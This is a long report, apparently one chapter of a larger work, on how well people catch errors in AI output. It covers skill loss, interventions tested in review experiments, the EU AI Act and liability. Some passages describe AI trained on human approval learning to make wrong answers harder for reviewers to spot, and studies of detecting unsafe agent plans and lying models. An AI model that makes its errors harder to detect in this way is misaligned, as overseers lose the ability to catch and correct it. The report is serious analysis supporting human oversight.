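There is stronger evidence that people learn less about a new task if AI does it for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

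The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%. It was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Scores differed most on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

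Quiz scores varied widely with how people used AI. The four who just had it write the code averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so more curious people may have scored higher however they used AI. But the results suggest that people can use AI and still learn if they do some of the thinking themselves.

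The experiment measured learning over about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library. The assistant was a chat system based on GPT-4o, a much older model than today's. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask at each step.

Longer-term data suggest that the link between AI use and skill varies from person to person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests. The paper suggests that these contests, which ban AI, select for people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.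 The finding is a correlation, and the researchers inferred AI use from the practice records.

Training with AI may even help in some settings. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily reflect who was in each group. An AI that points out polyps may also teach beginners what to look for, but they have little to do when an AI writes a whole program.

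Beginners may lose teaching as well as practice. Code review is one way experienced programmers explain their standards to newer ones. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 28% of those who gave a substantive answer about communication described their reviews of AI-written changes as blunter or less like mentoring. Some still taught newcomers, but first wanted evidence that the newcomer understood the code.

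### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person overseeing an AI agent needs to pay attention, know what the agent is doing, think critically and understand the task. They say long use of AI weakens these abilities, so the person becomes less able to catch the agent's mistakes. If developers then train the agent on that person's careless approvals, it may learn to produce work that is even easier to approve without thinking.

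Researchers have measured parts of this chain. The Polish colonoscopy study, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, is direct evidence that experts may perform worse without AI after using it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that people who rely on AI may never acquire the skill they need. In both studies, however, people used AI to help with their own work, so neither measured the effect of overseeing an agent.

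The evidence about critical thinking is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a survey by Gerlich that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike checking things may use AI more. They also cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. This may only mean they were doing less of the work at the time, and it doesn't show whether they would later miss more errors.

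The claim that overseers lose track of what an agent is doing rests largely on older research, such as Endsley and Kiris's 1995 description of the "out-of-the-loop" problem. A 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu is more relevant because it examined developers who use software agents. It found them "cognitively distant from the code they must review", which is different from becoming worse reviewers over time.

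The last step, in which poor approvals make the agent harder to oversee, is mostly an inference. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make wrong answers harder for people to spot. But their evaluators had not lost skill by overseeing AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the whole loop occurs. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential.

A direct test would be to plant errors in an agent's output and measure how many the same reviewers catch before and after several months of overseeing it, alongside a comparison group that keeps doing the work by hand. The existing data on reviewers can't replace this test. Within a session, testers in Anthropic's study became less likely to refuse dangerous commands, but tiredness or changed expectations could explain that without any loss of skill. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals increased at the same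 time as the workload, so the workload could explain the increase.

The argument also doesn't distinguish between thorough and shallow oversight. A reviewer who reads the code, predicts what it will do and runs her own tests practises most of the skills she needs, while one who just clicks "approve" practises none of them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants got better at finding defects over six tasks once they had seen some of their results. Reviewers may therefore lose skill only when their oversight is shallow. Rising workloads would then be part of the cause, because they push reviewers towards shallow checks.

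Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, since it found no lasting loss once doctors stopped using AI. But such recovery depends on a period of working without AI, and people may not keep to one. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

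Even a modest loss of skill would cause a reviewer who is short of time to miss more errors. In the earlier example, the reviewer had five minutes for each of 2,000 changes and missed 74 of 200 errors. If lack of practice made her take a third longer on average to find an error, she would miss about 94.

The effect on beginners may take longest to appear. Most of today's senior reviewers learned their work before AI could do it for them. An organisation could therefore give beginners' tasks to AI for years without seeing its detection rate fall, and discover the problem only when those reviewers leave and nobody is trained to replace them.

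## Which changes to the review process help people catch more errors?

An organisation that can't give its reviewers more time can still change what they see, when they see it and who else checks the work. In their 2026 framework for human oversight, Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are and whether the reviewer can identify them and intervene effectively. Most remedies that researchers have tested are meant to make errors easier to see or to make reviewers check more carefully.

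Changes that make reviewers more suspicious help them catch more errors, but may also lead them to make wrong changes to more correct outputs, so the benefit is easy to overrate. A good test therefore measures how reviewers perform when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see the AI's answer first tend to anchor on it. Requiring them to commit to their own answer beforehand might lead them to look again when the AI disagrees. Researchers call this requirement a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think at the moment they decide.

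*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test. 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

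When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the cognitive forcing groups. Cognitive forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people in the forcing groups did slightly worse, at roughly 67% instead of 72%. Participants found these versions more complex, and people tended to like and trust the system less when they did better at resisting its mistakes. The three kinds of forcing had similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

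Buçinca and colleagues also report that, on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. But the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) at picking out the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

A more recent trial tested early decisions in a medical setting and found no benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice steadily worse. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third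 ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half listened, gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% for the first ten sounds to 58% for the last ten. On those last ten, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 points, so deciding first may not have done any harm. But it didn't improve accuracy, as the researchers had predicted it would.

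Participants classified the sounds before seeing the AI's advice, and these first answers did not become less accurate as the system got worse. After seeing the advice, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes.

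Participants who decided first had a strong clue to how reliable the AI was, because they could see how often it disagreed with them. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree on about three sounds in ten with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on seven or eight in ten with one that is always wrong. But participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the system.

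The trial was artificial, since few systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. For the last ten sounds, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing. They meant it as a further clue, but it may have confused people. Still, other experiments suggest that giving a first answer protects people only weakly. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions, then discussed them with a chatbot. The average probability they gave to the chatbot's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%.

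Deciding first takes time because the reviewer has to do the task herself. That is practical for a quick task like judging a heart sound. But experts need almost four times as long to do a GDPval task as to review an AI's attempt at it, so doing the task first would remove most of the reason for using AI. Deciding first does keep reviewers practising, which Schlicker and colleagues think may help preserve their skills.

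A hospital could also record physicians' first answers and track how often they differ from the AI's. A sudden rise in disagreements would be a sign of a malfunction, even if each physician had assumed the mistakes were her own.

### Prompts to be careful

Telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and gave them advice on how to cross-examine it. Participants still got 71% of the questions right, while the chatbot alone got 75%. Telling half of them about a possible £6 bonus for effective questioning made no detectable difference.

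An organisation can also require people to approve each stage of the work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires them to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes of use, 35% of the 63 participants gave four or five out of five when asked how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked, but a compulsory approval step evidently doesn't convince everyone that checking is necessary.

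The nudges in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points. They gave physicians more information than a reminder to be careful would, showing them ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, generated by three other language models.

Everyone in the treatment group saw both kinds of information, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it differed between cases and could show physicians which cases to check more closely. But half of the cases contained planted errors, probably far more than a physician would meet in practice, so a nudge that only made physicians more suspicious could also have raised their scores. The same nudge might do much less good, or even some harm, if only one recommendation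 in fifty were wrong.

### Showing how reliable the AI is on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Participants made better decisions when they saw how well the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions.

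Reviewers can catch more errors if they know how accurate an AI system is on each kind of case, not just overall. Suppose a system handles 900 ordinary cases with 97% accuracy and 100 unusual ones with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, and it makes 67 errors, 40 of them in the unusual cases. A reviewer who knows only the overall accuracy has no reason to check some cases more closely than others, but one who knows the accuracy for each kind can concentrate on the unusual cases and find up to 60% of the errors in a tenth of the cases.

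The participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better. Reviewers may therefore not need to know how an AI works, as long as they know when to distrust it. For the same reason, asking reviewers whether a new display helped them understand the system is a poor way to test the display.

To use this remedy, an organisation needs a record of past cases with verified answers and a sensible way to decide which ones resemble the case under review. Unusual cases, where the reviewer needs the most help, have the fewest similar past cases. If the AI got all ten of the most similar cases right, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 26%.

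The record also has to be recent. Participants in the heart-sound trial had a reliability figure of 96%, which was badly misleading once the system began to fail. A record of similar cases from before the malfunction would have misled them too.

### Showing evidence or a verdict

An explanation can help a reviewer by giving her something to check, such as a quotation she can compare with its source. It can also persuade her that the answer is right, which helps only if that is true.

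The displays in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so participants could have found them by comparing the list with the picture, but few did. The displays also gave figures for carbohydrate and flavour, which made the advice look well founded but were unrelated to the mistakes.

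Researchers at Google DeepMind compared evidence and verdicts more directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people recruited online judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this work people saw, and warned them that it could be misleading. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident:

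| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

People who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained more when it was right but lost accuracy when it was wrong. A likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI misinterpreted it. The system guaranteed that the quotations matched the web pages word for word, so people could judge whether the quotations supported the sentence.

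The AI's confidence was more useful for choosing which sentences people should check than as a number on their screens. When people saw the AI's verdict together with its confidence, they relied too much on the AI. But accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% when the researchers accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was high and used people's majority verdict on the other 280. It rose to 91.3% when those people had the search results and quotations.

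In a later round, reviewers from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly, and the full display with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change as they improve.

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who researched questions after seeing GPT-4's answers were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each. For every question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online, for a total of roughly 1,700 hours. Half of them also had a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Freelancers got 73% of the questions right with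 the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4 got 75% right. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Jain and colleagues'. The freelancers saw GPT-4's conclusion before they looked for evidence, which may have led them to look for support for it. The questions, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban (an invented language), were also harder for laypeople, who get little help from evidence if they can't tell what it implies.

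Showing people arguments for both answers can also weaken the influence of a verdict. Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment read such arguments before talking to the chatbot. They did better than the rest when the chatbot's preferred answer was wrong, but the difference in overall accuracy (73% and 69%) was not significant. Jain and colleagues tried a similar debate format, which neither helped nor hurt.

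Some participants in the first experiment overcame a wrong answer by questioning the chatbot. The researchers read 72 conversations in which the participant was right although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot simply gave the right answer this time. Questioning can therefore work, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself or changing its answer, so it would be much less useful against an AI that was consistently wrong.

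A larger study in October 2026 suggests that AI help can make people worse at correcting the AI even when their overall accuracy barely changes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Some people worked alone, while others chose from up to three AI-written answers with reasons, or worked through a task that the AI had divided into parts and mostly filled in.

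The researchers took the most common answer from three people for each question. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, these groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when given a choice of AI-written answers. The divided tasks similarly lowered accuracy on questions that Google's Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on questions the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% with the two kinds of help.

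Offering people several answers to choose from didn't help much because they rarely chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another option was right, people who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which option was the AI's top answer. Offering a choice of answers or dividing the task also made people miss more unsafe plans. They correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with a choice of answers and 84.9% with a divided task.

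The study can't establish that the help caused these changes. On some questions, the assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could, so part of the harm may come from poor assistants. But the pattern matches Jain and colleagues' results for verdicts with reasoning, which helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

### Using an AI as a second reader

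Adding a second check can catch more errors without changing how the first reviewer works. For example, the classifier in Anthropic's test blocked most of the dangerous commands that people approved. Scientific papers are a harder test because their errors take more judgement to find.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with the human reviews the journals had used. The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the reviews.

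About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in none of the human reviews. Of these, 81.8% were correct, and 48.1% were also significant and well supported. The scientists often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One said that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

Someone still has to check the second reader's work. Between 82% and 86% of each AI reviewer's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers sometimes complained that a paper lacked something it contained. They also asked for things nobody in the field would expect, such as the public release of data that particle physicists normally keep within their collaboration. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but an editor using these three would have to discard about one criticism in six.

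Adding more AI reviewers brought diminishing returns. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap may be because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers made nearly nine on average, and short lists of the most important problems are more likely to overlap.

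Still, the same pattern appears in the overlap between AI and human reviewers' points. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with the 61% they would have raised if each had raised 27% independently.

### Why shared errors weaken a second check

Two readers who make the same valid criticism waste some effort but do no harm. The danger lies in the errors that both of them miss. Suppose each reader misses a share m of all errors. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss m² of them. If the misses have a correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both readers always miss the same errors, the share that both miss is:

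m² + φm(1 − m)

For two readers who each miss 20% of errors, this gives:

| Correlation (φ) | Errors both miss, per 100 | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.41 | 10.6 | 47% |
| 0.60 | 13.6 | 32% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |

The two middle values come from Shi and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between those of a person and a model. They measured wrong answers to questions, not errors missed in review, so the table is only an illustration. But it shows that a second reader as skilled as the first can add much less when the two tend to miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.60, the second reader catches less than half as many of the remaining errors as an independent reader would.

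The same arithmetic applies to the traffic light in the nudge trial. Agreement between ChatGPT and three other models is much weaker evidence than agreement from three independent experts, because the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. A check that works differently, such as a program that tests a network configuration against fixed rules, is less likely to share a language model's errors.

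Human reviewers are useful partly because they tend to make different errors from a model, but this advantage shrinks if they see the model's answer first. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who had AI help made errors that overlapped more with the AI's. So it makes sense for the person and the AI to read separately and then compare findings.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements. In the heart-sound trial, participants who had first decided on their own gave up too many right answers when they saw the AI's. An automatic rule can settle disagreements instead, and one did so successfully in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for each, picked after the results were known, was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. Disagreements could also go to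 a different reviewer who isn't told which answer came from the AI, but none of these studies tested that.

### Which remedies have held up

No remedy has yet worked consistently across different tasks and kinds of reviewer. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance among laypeople in 2021, but deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help physicians in 2026. The argument for deciding first is now more that it keeps reviewers in practice and helps detect malfunctions than that it catches individual errors.

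Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict has the best support. It improved fact-checking in two rounds of research by Jain and colleagues, but it stopped helping once people had practice, and all of the tests used the same task. One promising study supports telling reviewers how reliable the AI is on similar cases, and another supports having other models warn them about individual outputs. Both methods direct reviewers' attention to particular outputs, which general warnings and overall accuracy figures can't do.

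The evidence is more consistent about which changes fail than about which ones help. In experiments on meals, fact-checking and AI safety, people who saw the AI's suggested answers with reasons did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. An organisation that wants independent review should therefore let reviewers look at the evidence before showing them the AI's conclusion and reasons. If they are reviewing the conclusion itself, as with a draft report, they can at least see the source material first.

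There is stronger evidence that AI second readers find errors people miss, because they found many such errors in both Anthropic's test and Kim and colleagues' study. Neither study shows how much the final output improves once a person has dealt with the second reader's objections. To find out, an organisation could plant errors in its own work at a realistic rate and compare the final outputs with and without the second reader, counting both the errors that remain and the correct outputs that people make wrong.

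## What does the law ask of reviewers, and who is blamed when review fails?

The law already relies on human review, despite its weaknesses. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include systems that score exams, sort job applications or help decide who gets a loan, and safety components of critical infrastructure. An AI system that writes network configurations would probably count as high-risk only if it served as such a safety component, and most don't.

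### What Article 14 requires

The rules on oversight are in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces in its current form. It applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

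- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene while it is running, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

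Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but it doesn't generally require her to approve each output. A system that sends every letter at noon unless a clerk stops it could therefore comply. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

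Requiring awareness is a strange way to regulate automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it can't control how much time a hospital gives its radiologists for each scan. Awareness may not help much anyway, since people whom Recchia and colleagues warned about a chatbot's mistakes still did worse than the chatbot alone.

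### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
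| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers deployers (the organisations that use the systems) as well as providers. Both must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

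### What counts as a human decision

Until then, the main EU rule on human involvement remains Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

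The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, since Article 22 doesn't apply if a person really makes the decision. To prevent abuse, guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer's involvement to be more than a token gesture. She must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

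Courts have also examined how much influence human reviewers actually had. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the loan refusal.

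The 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to have been in a position to make a difference. The EDPS sets a stricter test, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A competent radiologist with full authority and access to every scan would satisfy the guidelines, but she would fail the EDPS's test if she made as many reports worse as she corrected.

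### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency whose algorithm makes false accusations can reply that a person makes every final decision, which reassures the public and moves responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

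The evidence supports a weaker version of the first objection. People often fail at oversight, but how often depends on the task and what they can see. The second objection still holds, because a policy that only requires a person to be present gives the same reassurance whether the reviewer stops 14% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, or 76%, as Hossain and colleagues' reviewers did with the clearest display.

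Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the agency's case. Michigan's fraud system would surely have failed this test, since so many of its accusations were wrong even after a person had reviewed them.

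Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They see this as a reason to design oversight better, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework also divides the work. Some people check individual outputs, others look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and compliance staff enforce the rules.

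Johann Laux has proposed a similar answer, called "institutionalised distrust". He argues that institutions should assume overseers are fallible too, and build in safeguards such as collective decisions and periodic reviews of overseers' mandates. Another possible reply is that Article 14 already requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", so a regulator could ask for evidence that people do oversee them effectively. But without finished standards, it is unclear how much evidence would be enough.

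Green and the Act differ most on what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas the Act will allow it if the provider has designed suitable oversight measures. Green's rule is safer where a wrong decision can ruin someone, as with fraud accusations. But the existing process makes mistakes too, and a strict demand for proof could keep a bad manual process in use. A fair test would compare the AI system and its reviewers with the process they would replace.

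### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the moral crumple zone, in Elish's words as quoted by the EDPS, "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense.

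One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious errors, and public attention focused on those errors more than on the automation that had left them unprepared. Elish claims that operators in such cases take a share of the blame out of proportion to their control, not that they are blameless.

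Review could easily produce such cases when there is too much AI output to read. A clerk who has to approve 500 letters in a day may have no real chance of finding the wrong one, even though her name is on the approval.

### What mock jurors decided

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Axios reported research on how jurors treat doctors who use AI. The main study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which Axios identified as lung cancer, in a patient who later died.

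The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One had no AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The results for the brain bleed were:

| What jurors were told | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its "all clear" results have a stated error rate | About 33% |
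| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim adds that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate.

The 73% figure is a weak test of the moral crumple zone, because in that version the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The version in which both missed the bleed is a better test. There, the AI's failure barely protected the radiologist, and the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance. Bettelheim also cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, which supports the claim that blame falls on the nearest person. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that US law also generally assigns negligence to the physician, while vendors have limited exposure.

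But Elish's idea also requires that the person had little control, and these radiologists could see the scan and made the final decision. In a better test, researchers would tell some jurors that the radiologist had only 30 seconds per scan, and let every juror divide the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor.

### Why liability rewards deference

Suppose an AI system flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is clear, and only one in 500 such flags is a real bleed. A follow-up scan costs $1,000, including the patient's time and worry, and a missed bleed does $300,000 of harm. Dismissing the flag is the better choice, because it does only $600 of harm on average. But the radiologist doesn't pay for the follow-up scan, and dismissing the flag exposes her to a lawsuit she would probably lose, so her safest course is to order the scan every time.

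Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This pressure can help if it makes a radiologist look again at a flag she was about to dismiss. It does harm when she accepts flags she has good reason to reject, because her review then adds cost without any benefit.

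A larger experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond missed warnings. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

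In the table, each pair of columns compares doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support:

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The AI's agreement raised the average rating in all six comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Among US adults, it raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. All three groups judged rejecting standard advice more harshly than accepting it, but judged rejecting and accepting nonstandard advice about equally. A doctor who cares only about liability would therefore never gain by rejecting the AI's advice, and would sometimes lose.

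Tacconelli and colleagues argue that this helps the use of medical AI, because fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following its advice. But it is a problem for review, which depends on people rejecting bad advice. The experiment used a single written case in which the patient had already come to harm, whereas real trials have lawyers, experts and more detail. It also can't show how doctors behave. Even so, managers can create the same incentive to follow the AI without a lawsuit by discouraging overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres.

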